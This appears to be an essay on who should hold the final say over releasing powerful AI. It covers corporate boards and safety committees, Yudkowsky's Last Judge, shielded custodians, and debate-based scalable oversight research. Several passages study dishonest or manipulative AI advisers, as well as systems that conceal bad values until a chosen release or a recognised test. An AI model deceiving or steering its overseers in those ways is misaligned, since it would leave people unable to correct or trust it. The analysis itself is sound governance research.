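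On Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The signers included the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

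The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust had caused it, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Her account is compatible with the review's finding, since a board that cannot trust its chief executive's reports will struggle to judge safety.

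The crisis is weaker evidence about whether a board can stop a dangerous model than people sometimes suppose, because the directors were not trying to stop one. They also gave the staff almost no explanation for firing the chief executive, even though many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and stood to lose that money. A board that had published evidence of a specific danger might have kept some of them on its side, much as the Bundesbank won over the German public in 1997. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, were more pessimistic, writing in 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

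### The committee that can halt a model

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Like Anthropic, which is the same type of company, it must balance a public purpose against its shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the business and the right to appoint and remove all its directors. California's attorney general agreed not to oppose the change, on conditions that OpenAI accepted in a memorandum. According to Stokel-Walker, the memorandum lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

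This power is narrower than the power to replace directors, and probably easier to use. Delaying one model need not cost anyone a job, and the committee can lift the order once the company has fixed the problem. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members are directors chosen by the Trust, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

OpenAI's committee affects a release only if it intervenes. Under the company's safety rules, an internal advisory group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and that decision stands if the committee misses a problem.

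There is no public record of the committee using its power to halt a release. This is weak evidence either way about whether the power works, because managers may have backed down early or the committee may never have dared to act.

The committee's independence is also hard to judge. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so replacing that board would mean asking some of them to remove themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has partly addressed the problem. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Christiano attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

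The foundation has a financial interest in OpenAI even where its directors do not. A delay that reduced OpenAI's value would also reduce the value of the foundation's 26% stake, leaving less money for charity. Anthropic avoided this conflict by giving its Trust a share that pays nothing.

Aprill still regards the settlement as stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants. The settlement also allows a state official, who is outside the company, to object if OpenAI breaks its promises. That is an advantage over Anthropic's Trust only if the official is willing to object, which Pennsylvania's attorney general was not in the Barnes case.

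### Legal power and usable power

A body may have the legal right to stop a model and still be unable to do it. It has to learn of the danger in time, judge it correctly, decide to act, and keep the decision in force after others object. The table multiplies made-up probabilities for these four steps, each conditional on success in the earlier ones, for three bodies that all have full legal authority.

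| Type of body | Learns in time | Judges correctly | Decides to act | Decision lasts | Stops a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can only dismiss the chief executive | 90% | 70% | 40% | 50% | 13% |
| Can halt one model | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 35% |
| Can halt one model, but is badly informed | 30% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 12% |

In this example, a narrower power makes the body nearly three times as effective, but poor information cancels the gain. Founders who spend months negotiating legal powers should probably put as much effort into deciding who must tell the custodians what, and when.

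Both companies largely control what their custodians learn. Outsiders cannot easily check how well this works because, as Aprill points out, companies don't have to publish much about their governance. Custodians could rely less on management if they had their own technical staff with access to the models, and if employees could report concerns to them directly. Staff would also help because custodians are short of time. Three of Anthropic's four trustees in October had full-time jobs elsewhere, so they could hardly review the safety evidence for every new model themselves. If custodians meet every few months, the company may also release a model between meetings, unless it has to wait for their answer.

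The law is a smaller obstacle than custodians might fear. In July 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a claim by shareholders of MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation whose lenders had taken control of it. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) explains that directors of such a company need not get the highest price when they sell it. The law protects their attempts to balance profit and purpose if they are informed, have no personal interest in the outcome, and reach a decision that a sensible person could approve. Directors who delayed a profitable model on good evidence would therefore probably be safe from shareholder lawsuits. The same rule protects directors who release the model, so it allows them to keep the company's promise but does not require them to.

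Financial pressure is harder for custodians to resist than lawsuits. Frontier developers need enormous computing power, and their suppliers are often also investors. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Strategic partners such as Google mostly hold nonvoting shares, but a custodian who halted an important model could still put that funding at risk. A company could reduce this risk by negotiating contracts that suspend revenue targets while a safety order is in force.

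Employees could support or defeat a halt. At OpenAI they defeated the board because they could leave together and another company was ready to hire them. Staff who joined because they cared about safety might instead threaten to refuse to work on a model that the custodians had tried to stop. But employees usually own shares or options, and few would welcome a delay that made them poorer. Anthropic's employees now also have some formal votes. If the founders ever ask them to help overrule the Trust, the trustees will need to have explained their reasons to the staff well before the vote.

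## A last judge over the result of moral reflection

The boards and trusts that oversee AI companies judge one model at a time and can be stricter about the next. In an older proposal, a custodian decides only once, about everything that comes afterwards. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI far more capable than any human should be given the goal of working out what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the people they wish to be, then acting wherever those wishes strongly agree. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in a sense Fred wants box B. The AI would make the same kind of correction to everyone's moral opinions.

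Such an AI would predict the result of a long reflection instead of waiting for people to carry one out. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, describes it as too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI and recommends using a simpler system to escape immediate danger first.

Yudkowsky worried that the calculation might run as designed and still harm people. The programmers could therefore appoint a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded, to look at the predicted outcome and answer 1 for yes or 0 for no. The AI would start only if the judge approved. Approving a bad future would be a wrongful release, and refusing a good one would be a wrongful retention. If the judge died or never answered, the AI would stay off, whereas a custodian's silence at the AI companies has the opposite effect.

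### Why the judge may only say yes or no

Yudkowsky writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Anyone who could edit the outcome would impose their own values on everybody else, whereas someone who only rejects it leaves humanity no worse off than before. Yudkowsky imagines competent al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely fear making a mistake. Most people would not want them to check that humanity had ended up following Islam, and by the same reasoning, judges with other convictions should not check for theirs.

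A judge who explained a refusal could steer the outcome. If the judge refused a future because it contained too little religion, the programmers could adjust the AI until it predicted more. A refusal without an explanation also gives the judge some influence if the programmers may try again. Yudkowsky would allow them at least three tries and put the influence from three at 1.6 bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Choosing among $n$ equally likely designs takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so three tries give $\log_2 3\approx1.6$ and sixteen give $\log_2 16=4$. Yudkowsky warned strongly against sixteen and thought a team whose first try failed should rethink its whole approach.

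By this count, a single try gives the judge no influence over which future people get, only over whether they get the one on offer. (Counting "stop the project" as a further possible result raises the figures to one bit for a single try and two bits for three.)

The table uses invented numbers to show two dangers of allowing more tries. In the third column, a biased judge refuses every design except the one in ten that leads to a future the judge privately wants. In the last column, the judge is honest, but only one design in twenty is good. The judge approves every good design and mistakenly approves a tenth of the bad ones.

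| Tries allowed | Influence over which future | Biased judge gets the future they want | Honest judge approves a bad design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.6 bits | 27% | 25% |
| 16 | 4 bits | 81% | 60% |

With an honest judge, about two-thirds of approved designs are bad, however many tries the team gets. Arbital similarly warns, without numbers, that if a team needed a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws nobody could see. This seems a stronger reason than the judge's influence for limiting the tries, because it applies even to an unbiased judge.

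Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing beyond the refusal. That would stop the judge from steering them, but it also threatens the judge with death for refusing. Most people in that room would look hard for reasons to approve. Isolating the judge until the project ended would keep what the judge saw secret nearly as well, without biasing the answer.

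### Whether the past should have a veto

Yudkowsky doubted whether anyone should look at the outcome, and asked how Americans of 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Some would have been glad that slavery was gone, while others would have been appalled that the federal government had forced abolition on every state. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He thought any good future was certain to contain something that would horrify people today, because moral progress changes what people regard as normal.

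The example largely leaves out the roughly one in six Americans who were enslaved in 1800. Most of them would presumably have approved of a future without slavery, whatever they thought of its marriages or music videos. So whoever chooses the judge may largely decide the answer, even when the answer is only yes or no.

The judge also faces a dilemma, because a judge who rejects everything shocking would have blocked the abolition of slavery, while one who tolerates every shock would approve anything. Shock is useful evidence only if bad futures are more likely to cause it than good ones. If Yudkowsky is right that good futures are certain to shock, merely being shocked gives the judge almost no evidence about whether a future is good or bad.

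Yudkowsky imagines a hard case in which the AI predicts that humanity would decide to let infants develop purely as their own minds direct, and that the infants would turn into strange beings who never become human adults. The judge sees grieving parents and reads a wise-sounding philosophical defence of the policy. Yudkowsky hoped that nothing like this would happen, but admitted that he could not answer ten such questions correctly.

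The decision is much easier in other cases, such as an AI that learned to value pictures of smiling people and might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. A judge could refuse that without taking sides in any serious moral dispute, because nobody would be left to benefit. A last judge is therefore much better suited to catching a broken calculation than to correcting humanity's morals. Yudkowsky wanted some help with morals too, and intended the judge to step in if a selfish 80% of humanity voted to disenfranchise the other 20%.

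Refusing to look also has dangers. In an example on Arbital, ancient Greeks build such an AI. If they look at the predicted future, they may reject it because nobody in it dies gloriously in battle. If they decline to look on principle, they may miss a programming error and be turned into paperclips.

The judge also has to consider what would happen after a refusal. Suppose humanity would still have a 60% chance of a good future if the judge refused, and that all good futures are equally good and all bad ones equally bad. The judge should then approve a design only if it gives a better than 60% chance of a good future. If a rival were about to launch something terrible and the chance after a refusal were only 20%, the judge should approve even a design with a 30% chance. For the same reason, a judge should usually be stricter when the team can try again than when a refusal would end the project.

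### Bostrom's case for a preview

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of check "ratification" in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his version, the designers first build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and ask it what the more powerful AI would do. The oracle could show reviewers pictures of the future, report the highest and lowest levels of well-being, and describe the lives of several people picked at random. It could also point out things the reviewers had not thought to ask about.

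Bostrom sees disadvantages in previewing the result. Rival groups might all accept Yudkowsky's plan while each expects the AI to confirm its views, but a preview would show them who had lost. Sponsors who had promised to do whatever was morally best might back out once they saw the sacrifices involved. And people who could reject every outcome they disliked might choose a future with no surprises and little room to grow.

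Bostrom still thinks it would be prudent to review the result, but would give the reviewer only a simple veto, to use a few times at most before the whole project ends. The veto is meant to prevent a catastrophe rather than to perfect the details. An AI with sound foundations could gradually correct its own smaller mistakes, and the universe has enough resources that the plan could waste some.

This conclusion seems right, because a quarrel among sponsors would be a far smaller loss than human extinction. The oracle is the weak point, because if its designers failed to teach it what people care about, it would have no way to choose which parts of the future to show the judge. Showing the judge lives picked at random would help, provided the oracle did not control the selection. The preview could also persuade the judge improperly, and Arbital warns that a simulated future might contain material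 that hacks the mind of anyone who looks at it. The judge would be safer choosing what to examine and starting with plain numbers and short descriptions.

### A false sense of security

*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* accepts that a judge could be useful but warns designers not to rely on one. If they launch an AI sooner because they trust the judge to catch any mistake, the judge may make everyone less safe. The essay compares them to a driver who would be safer without a seatbelt because he believes it prevents every injury.

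A judge's off switch may fail because somebody built it badly, or because reckless people who feel sure they have found the right goal for an AI remove it. Sensible people may disable it too. Suppose the judge keeps refusing to let a team launch its AI while a rival prepares to launch one whose goal is known to be terrible. The team might decide that the switch is probably faulty and launch without it. That decision could be reasonable given what the team knows, so it would be hard to prevent with a rule against recklessness.

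A switch that works can also do harm. In the essay's analogy, good brakes may let a driver reach a place where something worse than a crash happens. If a judge can recognise a malfunctioning AI but not a bad goal, the team will keep fixing malfunctions until the AI pursues the bad goal successfully.

Most of the essay concerns a different kind of judge, itself a product of extrapolation. The designers would give the switch to a prediction of what a particular person, Steve, would think after learning and reflecting far more than any living person can. Such a judge might be free of today's prejudices, just as an American of 1800, improved in the same way, might have accepted interracial marriage. But if the designers' method rests on a mistaken assumption about what a human mind is, it could produce a mind that is not really Steve's and that knows this. That mind might see that the AI's goal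 is bad but approve it anyway, because it feels that something non-human should not veto a human project.

Giving the living Steve a second veto would not help, because he doesn't understand the problem. The AI would not correct the mistake either, since it would be pursuing exactly the goal its designers defined.

The designers might try to prevent this by requiring the extrapolated mind to approve of the method that produced it. That could make matters worse if the method and the AI's goal depended on the same mistaken assumption. A mind that understood the mistake would reject the method and be disqualified. Only minds that missed the mistake, or didn't care about it, could become the judge, and they would probably approve the AI too.

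Broken switches, removal, rivalry and overconfidence threaten a living judge just as much as an extrapolated one. Only an extrapolated judge can fail because the wrong mind was extrapolated or because the minds that see the mistake were filtered out. A living judge can also share the designers' errors, perhaps because they all had the same education, but outsiders can check for this by questioning the judge beforehand. They cannot easily test an extrapolated judge, because nobody knows what the real Steve would think after centuries of reflection. These thought experiments do not show how likely an extrapolated judge is to fail, but they do suggest that a living judge is better for catching obvious disasters, even though an extrapolated one might understand arguments that no living person could follow.

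### From one judge to a council

Yudkowsky mentioned a vote of the programming team as an alternative to a single judge, but the team would then be judging its own work. In Arbital's version, extrapolated versions of everyone who contributed to the project vote on whether the AI may carry out the wishes of humanity as a whole, with votes weighted by how much each person contributed. If they refuse, the AI recalculates those wishes without the parts of people's minds that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. The extrapolated contributors then vote on the new result, and if they refuse again, the AI shuts down.

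The contributors have to decide whether each outcome is too horrible to allow, not whether they would prefer the alternative. To ensure this, the AI removes any strategic thoughts about the alternative from its model of them. That would prevent the bargaining one might expect on a human council. But the same method produces all the voters, so one mistaken assumption could mislead them all, and using a thousand voters would be hardly safer than using one.

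A council of living people has a different advantage, because its members can come from groups with opposed interests. Suppose a council in 1800 had three members: a slaveholder, a white abolitionist and an enslaved person. If a future horrified all three, that would be much better evidence of a disaster than one judge's horror. A lone objection is harder to interpret. The slaveholder might be the only one to object to a future without slavery, and the enslaved person might be the only one to object to a future in which slavery had spread. Counting votes would treat these objections alike, so the council would also have to ask whether the objector stood to lose power over other people or protection from them.

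A council can also reveal more than one bit. If nine members announce how many voted yes, the ten possible results can carry up to $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits. If they announce how each member voted, the limit rises to nine bits. Programmers with another try left could use that information to redesign the future to suit whichever members were easiest to win over. To prevent this, the council would have to announce only its decision, but it would then lose the protection that published reasons give against shared mistakes.

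The council could partly avoid this conflict by treating the two answers differently. It could keep its reasons for a refusal sealed until the team had no tries left. Its reasons for an approval are much less useful for steering the search, because an approval ends it. The council could publish those reasons and keep the right to withdraw its approval for a year before the AI started.

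## Whether shielded custodians can judge what reflection has produced

A council of living people may be able to recognise an obvious disaster, but the result of a long reflection may not be obviously good or bad. Suppose people and AI advisers work on moral questions for sixty years and conclude that the promise not to settle space should end. Custodians who have talked to the same advisers all that time can probably follow the argument, but the advisers have had sixty years to shape what the custodians find convincing. The founders could prevent this by limiting the custodians' contact with AI advisers, which is known as shielding. But shielded custodians may understand the argument no better than an educated person from 1900 would understand a paper on quantum computing.

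### What shielding costs

An invented example shows how much depends on the advisers' honesty. Half of all proposed releases are good. A right release gains 1, a wrongful release loses 10, and a refusal leaves things as they are. If custodians approve a share $g$ of good proposals and a share $b$ of bad ones, the expected value of each proposal is

$$V=\tfrac{1}{2}\,g-\tfrac{1}{2}\,(10\,b).$$

| Custodians | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Expected value |
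|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Shielded | 60% | 20% | −0.7 |
| Advised honestly | 95% | 2% | +0.375 |
| Advised dishonestly | 95% | 90% | −4.0 |

The shielded custodians are right 70% of the time but still do worse than a council that always refuses. Approving any proposals is better than always refusing only if the custodians approve good proposals more than ten times as often as bad ones, and they approve them only three times as often. If they took this into account, they would refuse every proposal, and founders who want that can do without custodians, as Lycurgus did.

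Taking advice beats permanent refusal only if the chance that the adviser is dishonest is below $0.375/4.4$, or about 8.5%. "Dishonest" here must also cover an adviser that sincerely holds the wrong values, or whose developer trained it to favour release, because either would do the same damage as a liar. Nobody has measured this chance for an AI adviser on this kind of question. A good record would not show that the chance is low enough, because an adviser that cared about one particular release could be honest until that release came up.

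The result also depends on the other numbers. If a wrongful release did only twice as much harm as a rightful one did good, the shielded custodians would be worth having, with an expected value of +0.1. Shielding therefore suits decisions that people can partly undo. If honest advice improved the custodians' judgment only enough for them to approve 70% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones, the expected value would be −0.15, so even a perfectly honest adviser would not justify approving anything.

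### Weaker judges of stronger advisers

How much honest advice helps is partly an experimental question. AI researchers study how people or weaker AI systems can judge the work of stronger AI systems, a problem called scalable oversight. In one proposed method, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, whether it is right or wrong.

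Early results were encouraging. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges about stories that only the AI advisers could read. Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time unaided, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. Making the advisers more persuasive made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. However, the judges had the unusual advantage of a software tool that marked every quotation that really appeared in the story, so the debaters could not fake their evidence. The judges could also have understood the stories if they had been allowed to read them.

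The gains are smaller when the judge lacks expertise. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the debates mostly corrected false beliefs and left people slightly above chance. Groups that voted, weighted by confidence, did best at 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy further.

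*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports that jargon, padding and similar stylistic devices moved human judges of detective puzzles 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

In the example, a custodian who is equally good at recognising good and bad proposals must be right more than about 91% of the time for approving any proposal to be worthwhile. People with verified quotations reached 88%, which is too low. Two judges with that accuracy would be enough if both had to approve and their errors were independent, but judges who read the same debate will tend to make the same mistakes.

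Judges often fail to use good criticism. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 logic puzzles that an AI judge got wrong after a debate. The judge's own faulty logic caused 11 of the errors, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used code and logic problems with answers that a computer could check. Adding a critic helped the weaker AI judge in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just noting the disagreement. The share of wrong answers the judges endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected almost no additional right ones, which is the improvement a custodian most needs. One written critique gave nearly all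 of the benefit.

All of these methods may fail if the gap in ability is large. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or see through an opponent. They estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger on a chess-style rating scale. In chess, a player with that advantage would expect to score about 91%. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, where guessing gives 50%, and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. More encouragingly, stronger judges were more accurate, and stronger debaters were no better at persuading the judge.

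Custodians judging a moral conclusion would probably do worse than the judges in these experiments, since they could not practise on similar cases with known answers.

### Whether advice wears away skill

Custodians who always work with advisers might also lose the ability to work without them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after doctors started using it routinely. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and might partly reflect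 over-reliance on AI.

The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so something besides the use of AI may have changed. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advised caution about blaming AI alone. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after, while inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

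So it is unclear whether AI use erodes even the skill of spotting polyps, which is very different from weighing moral arguments. A council could guard against the risk with little effort by having its members decide some practice cases without help every year.

Another medical study, a randomised trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), bears more directly on the example. Doctors with access to the AI model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. People can have access to a better-informed adviser without absorbing its knowledge, so the example's approval rates of 95% for good proposals and 2% for bad ones may be optimistic even with honest advice.

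### What a proof checker does for mathematicians

Mathematicians now regularly have to judge AI work that is too long or difficult for them to follow, and they do so better than custodians could. In autumn 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of five experts an AI-written proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The committee still spent weeks reviewing it, and withheld the material in the meantime. Douglas, Gross and colleagues explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the computer settles whether the proof is valid, but the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory,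 so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

The Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove in November, is a more extreme case. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody will read them all, but mathematicians can read the short statement at the end and let a computer check the rest. A mathematician who had never spoken to an AI system could accept the theorem on this basis, and the system's persuasiveness would make no difference.

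Part of this would carry over to ethics. A computer can check whether a moral conclusion follows from its premises, and philosophers already prove theorems in ethics. Gustaf Arrhenius, for example, has shown that no ranking of possible populations can satisfy certain sets of conditions, even though each condition seems hard to deny. Such a proof shows that people must give up at least one condition but not which one, so the custodians would still have to choose the premises.

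The custodians would also have to decide whether the formal premises mean what people mean by them. This is difficult even in mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also describes a 230,000-line proof about the equations of fluid flow, where critics disputed whether the formal statement captured the informal one. The Yang–Mills committee could compare OpenAI's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. But "fair" and "reflected for long enough" have no standard definitions, so an adviser seeking a release could hide many favorable assumptions in the definitions it chose.

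A more modest substitute is to use AI systems only to find mistakes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI verifier that found significant errors in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed, without using a proof checker. An error is often much easier to confirm than to discover. A council could let AI critics point out false claims, contradictions and missing steps in the case for release, but give no weight to any AI's opinion that the case is sound. A dishonest critic could still keep quiet about an error, or block a good release by raising many doubtful objections. But it could not argue for a release, and wrongful release is the worse error in the example.

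Agreement among AI systems could also serve as evidence. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, suggests that governments might give power to AI systems only if the leading models from rival companies all agreed on the plan, with investigators checking for collusion. This would make it harder for one company to promote its own values, but it would do less about errors that all the systems share. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 89.55%, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. Models trained on much the same text may likewise agree about ethics because they share the same errors.

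### Partial shields

Few institutions have tried complete isolation. Jurors may not research a case themselves, and a court occasionally confines them to a hotel, but first they hear both sides question each other's witnesses while a judge keeps out improper evidence. Cardinals electing a pope give up their phones and all outside contact, but they spend the days beforehand discussing the state of the Church with colleagues, including those too old to vote. The practice of locking them in began as a way to speed up an election rather than to block outside influence. After 1268 the cardinals took nearly three years to choose a pope, and during that time the authorities in Viterbo shut them in and cut their food.

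Juries and papal conclaves both inform their members first and isolate them afterwards. This works partly because jurors and cardinals can understand the question without years of preparation. Custodians judging a long reflection would need a much longer briefing, and an adviser could do the most harm during it.

Accepting only written submissions would keep an adviser from building a friendship with the custodians and would give them time to check its claims. But writing alone gives them little protection, since the debaters who swayed the judges of detective puzzles with jargon and padding also argued in writing.

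Opposed advisers have the best experimental support of any option. The results suggest that a council should choose a critic better than its own members at finding flaws, and check each criticism itself. One good written critique may be enough, though *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra round of rebuttal helped more when the judge was weak. Carro and colleagues used copies of one model as debaters in their experiments, but a council worried about being steered should again use models from rival developers.

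The council could instead rely on older AI models that people have studied for years. Developers could not have trained a model to favour a release that was first proposed after they froze the model. But an old model may struggle with new arguments as much as the custodians do. Carro and colleagues found that debates did not consistently help AI judges that were weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could have been due to chance.

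Engels and colleagues consider a chain in which each trusted model vets a slightly stronger one, which then vets the next. In their calculations, this often works better than having the weakest model vet the strongest directly, but every step has to succeed. If each of ten independent steps has a 90% chance of success, the whole chain succeeds about 35% of the time.

A waiting period could apply to the arguments as well as to the vote. If custodians read each argument ten years after its publication, they can also read ten years of objections to it. The Yang–Mills committee came to favour a short, fixed hold on material like OpenAI's, so that readers would get an assessment along with the proof. It also decided that the group applying such a policy should not set it, and released everything it was still holding, pending discussion among physicists. For the same reason, the founders of a council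 should set the waiting period themselves. A waiting period does not help if the advisers have steered the whole outside world in the same direction, because nobody will have written the objections.

Founders could also require two panels to approve a release, one that talks to the advisers and one that stays shielded. Suppose the panels behave like the advised and shielded custodians in the table and make their errors independently. With an honest adviser, they would together approve 57% of good proposals and 0.4% of bad ones, for an expected value of +0.265. With a dishonest adviser, they would approve 57% of good proposals and 18% of bad ones, for an expected value of −0.615. Using both panels beats permanent refusal if the chance of dishonesty is below about 30%, compared with 8.5% for the advised panel alone. But two panels also block more good releases, so the advised panel does better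 by itself if the chance of dishonesty is below about 3%.

The shielded panel is useful in this example even though it should never approve anything on its own, but its usefulness depends on what the briefed panel tells it. If the briefed panel passed on the adviser's best arguments and the shielded members became as likely to approve bad proposals as good ones, the limit would fall back to 8.5%. The briefed panel should probably report its verdict, the factual claims behind it and the strongest objections, and answer written questions, but not try to persuade the shielded members.

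The last option is to write conditions for release that custodians can check without hearing the argument. For example, the founders could require that five communities using different advisers had each come to favour release, that support had stayed above two-thirds for thirty years, that opponents had been free to publish throughout, and that people could still reverse the first steps. Shielded custodians could verify all of this from polls and records. An adviser that knew the conditions would try to influence the public instead of the council, which is harder but not impossible if billions of people consult the same few systems every day. Meeting the conditions would show that a conclusion had survived for a long time among people who could have rejected it, but not that it was true, and a shielded council could hardly learn much more than that.

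### Shielding by choice

Shielding assumes that people's values are fragile. The computer scientist Wei Dai argued for this view in a 2018 essay, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, comparing people to machine-learning systems, which can behave well on familiar inputs and badly on strange ones. An AI system that sincerely tries to find out what people like might hit on options or arguments that produce a strong response only because nothing in human experience prepared people for them. Dai also worried about deliberate manipulation. An attacker can measure progress towards a clear target, such as getting someone to say yes, while a defender has to protect the person's real values, which are much harder to specify.

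On this view, an honest adviser is not necessarily safe, and the table's division between honest and dishonest advice is too generous. The view also implies that the people doing the reflecting need protection as much as the custodians do.

Custodians may choose to shield themselves. Some writers on AI imagine a future in which people with firm convictions, such as religious parents, use loyal AI systems to filter out every idea that might change their own or their children's minds. One reply is that AI companies already tell their models to be objective, so a well-behaved model would refuse to filter so completely. Those who take the scenario seriously answer that people would buy obedient models instead, and that the only remedy might be to ban those models. They add that it would be illiberal for a government or a company to dictate how everybody must reflect, since families are already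 allowed to isolate themselves to a large extent.

Both sides have a point. If a third of humanity has sealed itself off, its steady opinions are poor evidence of reflection, but any council of custodians that ignored those opinions would be deciding whose reflection counts.

A shielded council can look uncomfortably like a family whose AI system filters out whatever might unsettle it, but the two differ in who controls the shield. The council's founders set its limits in advance, for a stated purpose, and can require it to read its critics. The family is under no such requirement, and its members may never learn what they are missing.

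### Handing the judgement to AI

Bentham's Bulldog would solve the dilemma by removing the human custodians once AI systems are good enough. In this view, AI could become wiser, kinder and faster than any human council, and people with the final say would often ignore its moral advice, especially unwelcome advice. A human veto would be like a beginner overruling the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Bentham's Bulldog does not propose doing this soon. The AI systems would first need to show strong evidence that they have no hidden aims, real ability in philosophy, stable values that still respond to argument, and a record of good decisions where less was at stake. In the meantime, humans would decide with AI advice, and an early handover should be reversible.

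The chess comparison leaves out that people know Carlsen is good because he wins games, and even a beginner can see who won. Ethics has no such clear results. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers on whether AI systems reason better than the best humans, but the philosophers would be judging arguments, so a system that was merely persuasive might pass. Chess players also have to move within a time limit, whereas a council can often wait.

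The two-panel example suggests when the comparison is right. A poorly informed veto makes things worse if the chance that the adviser is dishonest is below about 3%, and better if it is higher. Someone with very good evidence that an AI system's values were good should therefore agree with Bentham's Bulldog about the veto. The disagreement is mostly about whether people could get evidence that good. It is probably easier to get than proof that a particular moral conclusion is true, because researchers can test a system thousands of times and examine its workings. But a system with bad values could pass the tests if it recognised them, and whoever decided that the evidence was sufficient would be a custodian making a single decision with no later chance to correct it.

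Bentham's Bulldog also points out that refusing to hand over is not neutral, because humans have locked in terrible institutions before. This is the strongest part of the case, and it supports rules that make custodians reconsider the question rather than refuse for ever.

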